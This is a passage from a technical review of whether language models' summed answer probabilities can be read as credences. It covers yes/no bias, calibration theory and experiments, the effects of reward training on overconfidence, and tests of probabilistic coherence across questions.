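| Naming members of a category | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Frequency therefore explains part of the gap, but much of it remains. Even the corrected ratio isn't the odds that an answer is right. The two would be about equal only if the model were about as likely to give a particular right answer when asked for one as it would be to give that same answer if it thought the answer was wrong and was asked for a wrong one. That is unlikely for noble gases, because there are seven right answers and countless wrong ones.

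Training can bring the two probabilities closer together without making either more accurate. The *RankAlign* method trains a model to rank answers in the same order when it judges them as when it generates them. For Gemma-2-2B on trivia, this raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of right answers that the model accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%.

### A bias towards yes or no

Summing answers also avoids the problem that many models favour "Yes" or "No" whatever the question. Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose right answer was "Yes" and questions whose right answer was "No", and kept the lower score. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance on this measure. Some models leaned strongly towards "Yes" and others towards "No".

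People tend to agree with statements in surveys, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found the opposite in five models. When a choice between two labels became a yes-or-no question about the first label, the number of answers against that label rose by between 31% and 203% in English. For GPT-4o, the share of such answers rose from 37% to 63%. The texts were all legal documents, and the results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

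Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, citing a further set of questions, "Do you disagree that…?", in which "No" supports the first label. Most models answered "No" to these questions more often than they had originally chosen the second label. But the relevant comparison is with how often they had originally chosen the first label, and all five models supported that label less often than before. The English counts therefore fit a tendency to reject the proposed label better than a preference for the word "no".

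The models that Davidson and colleagues tested mostly leaned towards accepting statements. Across share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, GPT-5.4 accepted 82% of true statements but rejected only 64% of false ones. With more reasoning, the figures were 90% and 61%. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, more reasoning raised acceptance of true statements from 71% to 91% but lowered rejection of false ones from 54% to 43%, so it became more likely to accept a statement whether or not it was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no bias.

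Asking about both $p$ and not-$p$ can correct for a constant bias. If the bias multiplies the odds of "Yes" by the same factor in both questions, the factor cancels:

$$\text{corrected odds of } p = \sqrt{\frac{\text{odds of "Yes" for } p}{\text{odds of "Yes" for not-}p}}$$

For credences of 0.90 in $p$ and 0.30 in not-$p$, the odds are 9 and 0.43, and the corrected odds for $p$ are about 4.6, or a credence of 0.82. However, the corrected credences in $p$ and not-$p$ always sum to 1, so the correction also hides any real incoherence. It fails if the model mishandles negation, as Hasan and colleagues' results suggest often happens.

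A yes-or-no question can also produce a number when the model has almost no information. Several of the models Davidson and colleagues tested often declined to give old lottery numbers, but none ever declined to judge whether proposed numbers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes based its judgment on the question itself. It reasoned in one reply that statements in such prompts usually match the official record, and in another that someone might have made up the numbers to test it. Like a list of options, the question can change the credence it is meant to measure.

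## When summed probabilities match accuracy

A class probability of 0.7 is a better candidate for a credence if answers with that probability are right about 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found that base models meet this standard on several kinds of question, although nobody trains them to. Their proposed explanation starts from the loss that pretraining reduces.

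### Measuring calibration for meanings

A function $B$ takes a question $x$ and a complete answer and returns a meaning class. Let $\pi_x(k)$ be the class probability of class $k$. The most probable class, $k^*$, counts as the model's answer, and its probability counts as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated in this sense if, at every level of confidence $c$, the share of right answers is also $c$:

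$$\Pr\big(k^* \text{ is right} \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\big) = c$$

The probability on the left is a frequency over a set of questions. To estimate it, Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and used the share in the largest class as the confidence. This slightly overstates the confidence when the leading classes are about equally likely. For example, if two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the larger share among 50 samples averages 0.56.

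They summarized the results with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% right, and answers 300 questions with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is (100 × 0.1 + 300 × 0) / 400 = 0.025.

### Calibration and training loss

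The main theorem connects calibration to the loss, which for each question is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reference answer $y$. Imagine adjusting a trained model as follows. For each level of confidence $c$, choose a number $\tau(c)$ between −1 and 1. Multiply the probability of every string in the top class by $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescale so that all strings sum to 1 again. The model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no choice of $\tau$ lowers its average loss:

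$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y \mid x)\big] \leq \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\tau(y \mid x)\big] \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

Consider the questions on which a model has a confidence of 0.7 but gets only 60% right. Multiplying every string in the top class by 6/7 and every other string by 4/3 lowers the confidence to 0.6. The loss then rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154, when the top class is right, and falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288, when it is wrong. The average change is a reduction:

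$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023$$

A miscalibrated model can therefore always be improved in this way. To see why a calibrated one can't, let $a$ be the accuracy at confidence $c$. The adjustment changes the average loss at that level by:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

This curve has a slope of $c - a$ at $\tau = 0$ and bends upwards everywhere. If $c = a$, its lowest point is at $\tau = 0$, so any adjustment increases the loss.

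The theorem holds for any function $B$, even one that sorts answers by their first letter, so it doesn't explain why meanings in particular should be calibrated. In the theorem, a right answer is one that matches the reference text, so if the texts repeat a myth, predicting the myth gives the lowest loss. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory allows miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions.

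### Predicting the answer before writing it

The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining makes every improvement the model could easily learn. Earlier work proved a related but weaker claim about networks of slightly different sizes.

The remaining question is when a model could easily learn to reweight its top class. It can't change the probability of a class directly, because it only controls the probability of the next token. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up in the top class once a particular token comes next. Before rescaling, the adjustment multiplies that token's probability by:

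$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

In the example with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, $e^{\tau}$ is 0.643. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" If the first token is "Paris", the answer is certain to be in the class, so $g$ is 1 and the factor is 0.643. "Rome" rules the class out, so $g$ is 0 and the factor is 1. "It", which could begin "It's Paris" or "It's Rome", might leave $g$ at 0.7, which gives a factor of 0.75. After rescaling, the factors are 6/7 for "Paris", 4/3 for "Rome" and 1 for "It".

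To make this correction, the model must estimate how likely it is to give each kind of answer before it generates the words. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could then use these estimates to make the correction. They conclude that a base model should be calibrated for meanings if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution over meanings from the question alone, even if it can't identify the right answer.

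This account predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, and suggests that calibration may fail when a model has to work out its answer in writing. It makes no prediction about models trained on a different objective, such as reward.

### Base models and post-trained models

The experiments consisted of more than 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of math problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a few words, in a full sentence or after written reasoning.

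Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a sentence. Model size made no clear difference to calibration. A small model gets fewer answers right, but its class probabilities are correspondingly lower.

Many post-trained models were overconfident. One comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained on example responses, and a version trained further on pairs of better and worse responses. The last was clearly the worst calibrated. The first two both learned by predicting given text, which is the objective in the theorem, so the result fits the theory, though it comes from one family of models. The comparison also suggests that the kind of tuning matters, whereas the abstract of the conference version attributes the loss of calibration to instruction tuning in general.

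Overconfidence also appears in larger commercial models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 89% of the samples on average but was right only 48% of the time. Even when at least 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time.

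Some of that agreement came from the format. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order for only 56% of them. A few questions also seem to have wrong answer keys. But in a small check with ten samples per question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar gap, with an average share of 0.94 and an accuracy of 58%.

Adjusting a model's temperature can partly correct poorly calibrated class probabilities. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models' class probabilities were poorly calibrated on trivia and other factual questions at temperatures of both 0.5 and 1, the two settings used in the main work on semantic entropy. Choosing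 a single temperature to reduce the loss on separate questions with known answers improved calibration and outperformed more flexible corrections, which can adapt to filler words that carry little meaning.

Fitting the temperature makes class probabilities better forecasts of accuracy, but it requires knowing the correct answers. According to Keeling and Street's argument about temperature, it also leaves any credences the model may have unchanged.

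### Rewards and repeated mistakes

Reinforcement learning encourages overconfidence because, as with the biased coin, always giving the more likely answer maximizes the expected reward. If a model has credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in two answers, always giving the first yields an average reward of 0.7, compared with 0.58 for giving the answers in those proportions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this kind of training raised models' confidence and worsened their overconfidence on mathematics problems.

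Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that this reward treats all wrong answers alike, so a model can learn to repeat one mistake until it looks as certain as a right answer. They added a second reward, which favours right answers that agree with the model's other samples and wrong answers that don't. The table gives the average ECE over four sets of questions:

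| Model | Before training | Reward for right answers | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

Rewarding only right answers barely changed calibration here, so doing so doesn't always harm it. The second reward clearly helped, but it doesn't train a model to answer in proportion to its credences. In the example with two possible answers, it also gives an average reward of 0.58 for answering in proportion and 0.7 for always giving the likelier answer. It helps by spreading out a model's wrong answers when many are possible.

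Yu and colleagues calculate the confidence in this table as $e^{-\text{SE}}$, where SE is the semantic entropy, so it isn't the class probability either. For two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the confidence is 0.72.

### Answers reached through reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of an answer $a$ becomes a sum over all the reasoning texts $r$ that could come before it:

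$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The last factor is often close to 1, as with the letters in multiple-choice tests, so most of the uncertainty is about which reasoning the model will write.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. On school problems, they were underconfident after reasoning. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to each problem reach the right number, and the rest contain mistakes that lead to many different wrong numbers. The most common answer is then always right, so its accuracy is 100%, but the model's confidence in it is only 0.6.

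The 0.6 is the correct probability that a single solution is right. It is too low only for the most common answer among many solutions, because that answer is more reliable than any single solution. Someone who makes a slip in 40% of long calculations could be nearly certain of a result after repeating the calculation fifty times. The class probability partly measures how often the model makes slips, and a model that could compare its own solutions might have good reason for a much higher credence.

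According to the theory, training doesn't correct this underconfidence because the model can't predict from the question alone which answers its reasoning will produce. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen base models and all three answer styles. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict the distribution of its final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the original model was well calibrated. It predicted badly mainly for answers reached through reasoning, which were also the poorly calibrated ones. The test doesn't use the correct answers, so it could in principle identify unreliable class probabilities on unsolved questions.

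Reasoning can leave a model overconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on the competition problems. In Ding's data, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason about the GPQA questions raised the accuracy of its most common answer from 52% to 58%, while the average share of that answer stayed at about 0.8. Because the model was already overconfident, the higher accuracy narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence, and the ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.22.

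In the largest follow-up, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They asked up to 20 models questions in science and mathematics and collected 685,000 responses. In instruction-tuned and reasoning models, the share of samples with the same final answer was well calibrated, even when the reasoning ran to thousands of words. For most models, P(True) and confidence stated in words had little relation to accuracy.

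The task may partly explain the difference from the earlier results. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong. Three of every four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. Ding's test scored only the model's choice among all four.

One of their summary measures is also lenient, because the correlation between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels can be perfect even when a model is overconfident. For example, accuracies of 30%, 40% and 50% at confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 have a correlation of 1. Their calibration plots and ECE values don't have this weakness, but they are based on only ten samples per prompt.

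The same study shows why it matters to sum over reasoning texts. By the end of their reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one option, whether or not it was right. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose reasoning covered several options, left the probability more spread out. The final token's probability therefore depends on each model's style of reasoning. Müller and colleagues suspect that the models differ because of their training, but couldn't test this.

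### Class probabilities as measurements

Dixon takes another approach, treating class probabilities as instrument readings that need correction before they can serve as probabilities of anything outside the text. The target is a posterior, the probability of each state of the world given the evidence. This posterior has to be defined without using the language model.

In the medical example, where "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" count as one meaning, the calculation has three stages:

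| Stage | Urgent | Routine | Insufficient information | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up each meaning | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rescale the covered meanings | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 | kept as a warning |
| Apply the fitted correction | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.01 | |

The correction comes from other cases with known posteriors. In the experiments, it is a linear function of the log ratios between class probabilities. In this example, it turns a clear preference for "urgent" into a near tie with "routine".

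Responses that fit none of the declared states go into a separate category. Dropping them without saying so would make the remaining numbers look more reliable than they are, because rescaling magnifies errors. Dixon proves that if errors in grouping and in the probabilities add up to 0.03, the total error after rescaling is at most 0.075 when the responses that fit a declared state have a combined probability of 0.80. If their combined probability is only 0.20, the error can be as large as 0.30, and the user may do better to reject the estimate.

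In the main experiment, Dixon gave two small OpenAI models 520 artificial scenarios, each with three possible states and a known exact posterior. Dixon fitted the correction on 240 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. The average Jensen–Shannon error, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was about 0.04 for both models. Regions designed to contain the true posterior 90% of the time did so in 94% of test cases for one model and 90% for the other.

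The entropy of the models' answers had almost no correlation with the entropy of the true posterior before the correction (−0.001), but the correlation was 0.74 afterwards. A spread-out distribution over the uncorrected answers therefore did not indicate that the evidence was unclear, even though the answers contained information about the posterior. More measurements would hardly have helped, because variation between repeated measurements of the same scenario caused less than 2% of the squared error.

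Rewording the prompt without changing the information usually made little difference, with the estimates staying within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states lowered these figures to 70.8% and 81.3%. This test used only 24 scenarios, but the drop is a problem for reading the estimates as credences, because the order of the same information shouldn't change what a rational reader believes. When Dixon replaced a piece of evidence with a contradictory one, the estimates moved in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of cases.

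The models in the main experiment had to choose among three fixed codes, which together received nearly all the probability. The experiment therefore tested the correction, but not how free-form answers are grouped or how uncovered ones are treated.

A good correction also doesn't require good credences. If a model put 0.2 on rain whenever the true chance was 0.8, and 0.8 whenever it was 0.2, a fitted correction would swap the numbers and recover the true chances. The corrected probabilities would be what an observer should conclude from the model's answers. Dixon does not claim that they are the model's own beliefs.

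### What calibration leaves open

Calibration is an average over a set of questions. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on 50 geography questions and 50 history questions, and gets 90% of the geography questions and 50% of the history questions right. It is calibrated on the whole set but underconfident on geography and overconfident on history. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a base model to be calibrated on each subject separately if it can easily tell which subject a question belongs to. Trivia and mathematics meet this condition, but questions that share only a hidden trap may not.

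Their test also covers only the top class. Suppose a model repeatedly gives its top answer 0.6, its second 0.3 and all others combined 0.1. If the top answer is right 60% of the time, the model passes, even if the second is right only 5% of the time and one of the others 35%. A credence of 0.3 in the second answer would then be six times too high. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect all the class probabilities to be calibrated, because a model would have to learn too many adjustments.

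A model can also be well calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence. If a model gets 60% of questions right and always gives its most probable answer a probability of 0.6, its ECE is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Another model might have a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions and get 90% of them right, and a confidence of 0.3 on the other half and get 30% right. It has the same overall accuracy and ECE as the first model, but its AUROC is 0.81.

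Müller and colleagues warn that a model's confidence can match its accuracy by accident when its scores cluster near its average accuracy. They therefore plot accuracy at each level of confidence and show how many answers fall there. Nakkiran and colleagues plot the same things. Their base models' confidence varied between questions, and accuracy rose with confidence, which wouldn't happen if a model gave every question the same confidence.

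## Whether summed probabilities fit together across questions

Class probabilities for a single question always add up to 1, whatever the model's credences. If nine of 16 sampled answers name Denver, five name Los Angeles and two name Chicago, the shares are 9/16, 5/16 and 2/16, which sum to 1. Credences also have to fit together across questions, and counting answers does not guarantee that. A model could name a French city in 80% of its answers to "In which city was she born?" but name France in only 60% of its answers to "In which country was she born?"

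### Credence and generation

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Krish Matta and colleagues separate two quantities that work on sampling usually treats as one. For a question $x$ and a meaning class $y$, the credence function $c$ is the model's degree of belief that $y$ is the right answer. The generation distribution $g$ is the probability that a sampled answer falls in $y$:

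$$c(x, y) = P(y \text{ is the right answer to } x) \qquad g(x, y) = P(\text{a sampled answer to } x \text{ is in } y)$$

Sampling estimates $g$. It also estimates $c$ only if $g(x, y) = c(x, y)$ for every question $x$ and answer $y$, an assumption called sampling faithfulness. Research on semantic entropy and on voting among samples relies on this assumption, usually without stating it. The assumption fails if training on rewards has taught a model to always give the more likely answer.

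Matta and colleagues test whether the measured numbers could come from any coherent credence function, without assuming that a model has coherent credences.

### Five tests

The main experiment used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model. The table lists the five tests, with invented examples, and the results when confidence is measured as the share of 16 samples that have the same meaning. The second and third tests use questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?"

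| Test | Example of what coherence requires | Result for sampled shares |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Denver, Los Angeles and all other answers sum to 1 | Holds by construction |
| Conjunction | 0.8 for "Fincher directed it" and 0.7 for "Denver", given Fincher, make 0.56 for the whole question | Mean deviation 0.257 |
| Entailment | Confidence on the whole question is no higher than the 0.7 for the second step | Violated on 31.0% of questions |
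| Rewording the question | "Where was Fincher born?" and "What is Fincher's birthplace?" get the same confidence | Mean shift 0.163 |
| Rewording the answer | "Denver" and "It was Denver" get the same confidence | Holds by construction |

The study also measured confidence by asking the model to state it and by using Kadavath and colleagues' P(True). Both methods failed normalization badly, with totals that differed from 1 by an average of 5.055 for stated confidence and 4.132 for P(True). A model that gives six different answers and rates each as nearly certain has a total of about 6. Both methods also gave different scores to different wordings of the same answer.

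Stated confidence did much better on conjunction, with a mean deviation of 0.060, though P(True) did not (0.268). For scores of this kind, the paper also reports entailment violations of only 4.9% and a mean shift of 0.025 under rewording. But nearly all of these scores were close to 1, and if every confidence is about 1, the product rule holds because 1 × 1 = 1. The scores would be just as consistent if they contained no information about which answers were right.

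Matta and colleagues tested nine further models on up to 200 questions per task. They report entailment results for only five, with violation rates from 14.3% for Llama-3.2-3B to 40.0% for Llama-3-8B. The standard errors imply that each rate is based on only about 14 to 40 questions, so these rates are very rough. Conjunction deviations for the same five models ranged from 0.244 to 0.320, close to the main result.

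Rewording the question shifted the nine models' confidence by 0.252 to 0.677. These shifts may be larger than the 0.163 partly because of the number of wordings. The main text describes 1,500 facts with two wordings each, but an appendix describes 35 facts in 214 prompts, or about six wordings each. The gap between the highest and lowest of six numbers is usually larger than the gap between only two numbers.

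### A coherent model can fail

Two of the tests can count an ordinary mistake as incoherence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that David Lynch directed *Fight Club* and 0.1 that David Fincher did. It is certain that Lynch was born in Missoula, but has a credence of only 0.4 that Fincher was born in Denver. If asked where the film's director was born, it should answer "Missoula" with a confidence of 0.9. When the tester then supplies the correct director and asks where Fincher was born, the model's best answer has a confidence of 0.4.

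The entailment test counts this as a violation because 0.9 is higher than 0.4. The conjunction test compares 0.9 with 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, a deviation of 0.86. Yet the model's credences are coherent. Matta and colleagues argue that the second step must be easier once the model knows the first answer. It is easier to answer correctly, but correcting a confident mistake can leave a model less sure of its next answer. Some of the 31.0% may therefore come from coherent models that were wrong about the first step.

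### What sampling can produce

Sampling noise could also cause violations. If an answer's true probability is 0.5, its shares in two sets of 16 samples from the same distribution differ by 0.14 on average, not far below the measured shift of 0.163. If the true probability is 0.9, the average difference is about 0.08. Much of the apparent effect of rewording could therefore be noise, depending on how the probabilities are spread.

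Noise can also produce violations in the entailment test, if any excess counts as one. When the best answers to both questions have a probability of 0.5, the share for the whole question is higher than the share for the second step 43% of the time. When the probabilities are 0.5 for the whole question and 0.6 for the second step, this still happens about 23% of the time. Noise explains the conjunction result less well. In the example with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.56, it would produce an average deviation of about 0.14, roughly half the measured 0.257.

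Noise usually shrinks with more samples, but when Matta and colleagues went from 4 to 16 samples for six models, the shift under rewording grew from 0.438 to 0.508. They therefore reject noise as the explanation. This is good evidence that wording matters, though it doesn't cover the other tests.

The temperature was 0.5, not the 1 that Keeling and Street recommend, and lowering the temperature can make a coherent distribution incoherent. Suppose that all answers are single tokens and that, at temperature 1, the best answer to the whole question has a probability of 0.6, with 40 alternatives at 0.01 each. The best answer to the second step has a probability of 0.7, with one alternative at 0.3. These probabilities respect entailment. At temperature 0.5 they violate it, because the 0.6 rises to 0.99, since each of its alternatives has such a low probability, while the 0.7 rises to 0.84.

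The study leaves refusals and unfinished answers out of the shares, so a model that declines to answer 12 times and says "Denver" four times gets a confidence of 4/4. A Qwen model decides which answers have the same meaning, including those from the nine other models. If it treats "Denver" and "Denver, Colorado" as different answers for one question but not for the other, it can create a violation. The paper cites an accuracy of about 94% for such judges on short factual questions.

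Even a violation free of these problems could come either from incoherent credences or from samples that don't faithfully reflect the credences. Matta and colleagues suggest that the rewording tests can help to tell which. On their argument, if a measure of confidence is stable under rewording but still breaks the axioms, the credences are incoherent. Sampled shares changed when the question was reworded, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

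Stability wouldn't establish sampling faithfulness either. A model that always gave the same answer to a question, however it was worded, would give that answer a share of 1. It would pass the entailment and rewording tests whatever its credences were.

### Total probability

The law of total probability avoids the problem with the Lynch example, because it covers every possible first step $z$ and not just the right one:

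$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

For "The director was born in Missoula", this gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, as it should.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law on seven models, using probabilities that the models stated. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. Separate prompts ask for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source, the Gazette, is careful, and the probability of closure if the Gazette is careful or careless. The correct numbers fit together:

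$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

The probabilities that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave directly differed from the sums of the probabilities they gave for the parts by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. In log-odds, their average gaps were 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent model. All seven models did almost perfectly on self-contained problems that stated every number and had a single set of causes or sources to consider. Gaps were largest when the prompt used words like "usually" and the claim combined several parts.

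Potash also repeated some questions in three wordings to separate noise from persistent incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove much of them. Gemini's gaps persisted, and their estimated size was 0.28 after correcting for noise. Such a correction would have helped in the tests with 16 samples. But these items supply the evidence in the prompt, so they test how well models reason with it and provide little evidence about facts stored in their weights.

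### Different readings of one model

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared two ways of reading probabilities from the same model. They asked Qwen3.8-27B whether one of three labels applied to a text, and separately whether it did not apply. One reading used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, and the other used probabilities that the model stated. They also tested Jev, a model built to return a probability instead of text. There were 480 pairs of a statement and its negation:

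| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of each pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with both below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with both above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average sum over the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Qwen tended to reject both the statement and its negation when judged by its first-token probabilities, but more often accepted both when judged by its stated probabilities. Both readings came from the same weights, so at least one misrepresents whatever credences the model has. Repeating the questions changed the first-token probabilities very little, so noise doesn't explain their violations. However, Li and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question, which may account for some of the effect.

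A perfect predictor of text can also give conflicting probabilities. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proves this with two authors who each write half of a body of text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. If the first writes 70% of the formal passages and the second writes 70% of the informal ones, a perfect predictor gives a probability of 0.7 that a formal passage affirms the claim and 0.3 that an informal one does.

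The two probabilities are good predictions about authors, because style is evidence of who is writing. They can't both be credences in the claim, because the style of a question is no evidence about whether the claim is true. More data would not remove the conflict, because the text really has this pattern. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer would not remove it either, because the two probabilities already cover every way of affirming the claim.

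Dragonevskiy then measured first-token probabilities in small models, asking about the same propositions in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The probabilities differed between formats by about 0.30 on average for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.13 for one with 7 billion. Within each format, a typical set of related answers was close to coherent. But the larger model gave probabilities near 0 or 1 to almost everything, and part of its apparent coherence comes from this crowding, as it did for the stated scores near 1.

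### Distance from coherence

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how far a set of stated probabilities is from the nearest coherent set. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next return would fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to both together. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. Raising the first two and lowering the third by about 0.011 each makes them coherent.

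The average distance ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Repetition hardly helped GPT-OSS-120B, which gave identical answers in 95% of cases. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated its incoherence, as does sampling many answers to one question and dividing by the total. But both methods make the numbers fit together whether or not separate beliefs would. An irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the separate answers less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs.

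In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) probed models' activations to estimate whether each model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They tested 12 models on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. For each pair of statements, they also probed a conditional of the form "Given $x$, $P$".

At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, but most were close. The typical adjustment needed for coherence was 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for treatments and 0.062 for definitions. These numbers come from a probe trained on labelled statements, not from sampled answers or statements of confidence. They therefore avoid the assumption of sampling faithfulness, but they do assume that the probe recovers the model's own degree of belief.

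Dies and colleagues define the stability of a belief as the share of the other statements the model doesn't reject that, when assumed true, leave its confidence in the belief above a threshold. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also give some credence to Oslo being in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable.

In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, among beliefs of similar strength, the less stable ones shifted more on average when a user challenged them. Most of the individual differences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the pattern holds, two beliefs with the same class probability could respond quite differently to objections.

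### How much coherence a credence needs

People's probabilities are often incoherent too. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared stated probabilities about the 2020 US presidential election from 553 people with those from GPT-5. People rated a conjunction, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, as more probable than one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. The sum of the probabilities for the two candidates in a state differed from 1 by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5.

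GPT-5 had some help with that last test because its prompt included its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so its answer about Trump in Ohio was in the prompt when it was asked about Biden in Ohio. The people also answered these questions in one block, but they had to make the connection themselves. The comparison doesn't show how coherent GPT-5's answers would be across separate conversations.

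Some theories of human judgment attribute these errors to the step from belief to report. In one, people have coherent probabilities but add noise when they express them. In another, the Bayesian sampler, they draw a few samples from memory, fewer for complex events, and adjust the result towards a prior expectation. Imannezhad and colleagues also describe a rival theory based on the mathematics of quantum probability, in which considering one event changes the state from which a person judges the next. The first two theories draw the same distinction as $c$ and $g$, and show that incoherent reports don't rule out coherent credences, in people or in models.

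If having credences required perfect coherence, almost nobody would have them. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a large set of propositions for full coherence is NP-complete, so no practical believer can be expected to achieve it in general. A common argument for the probability axioms is that anyone who bets at incoherent probabilities can face a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. That argument is about what credences should be like, and Hofweber and colleagues likewise treat coherence as a standard that a believer can fail to meet.

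Perfect coherence wouldn't be enough either. In Li and colleagues' test, a system could pass every check by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3, regardless of the text.

The kind of incoherence matters as well as the amount. Someone who rates a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts can still have a definite credence in each part, despite combining them incorrectly. When the probability of a single proposition changes with the wording or format of the question, it is less clear that there is a single credence in it. In the smallest Qwen model, the average difference between formats was 0.30. With a difference that large, a proposition could get 0.65 in one format and 0.35 in the other, which would suggest that the model believes it in the first case but not in the second.
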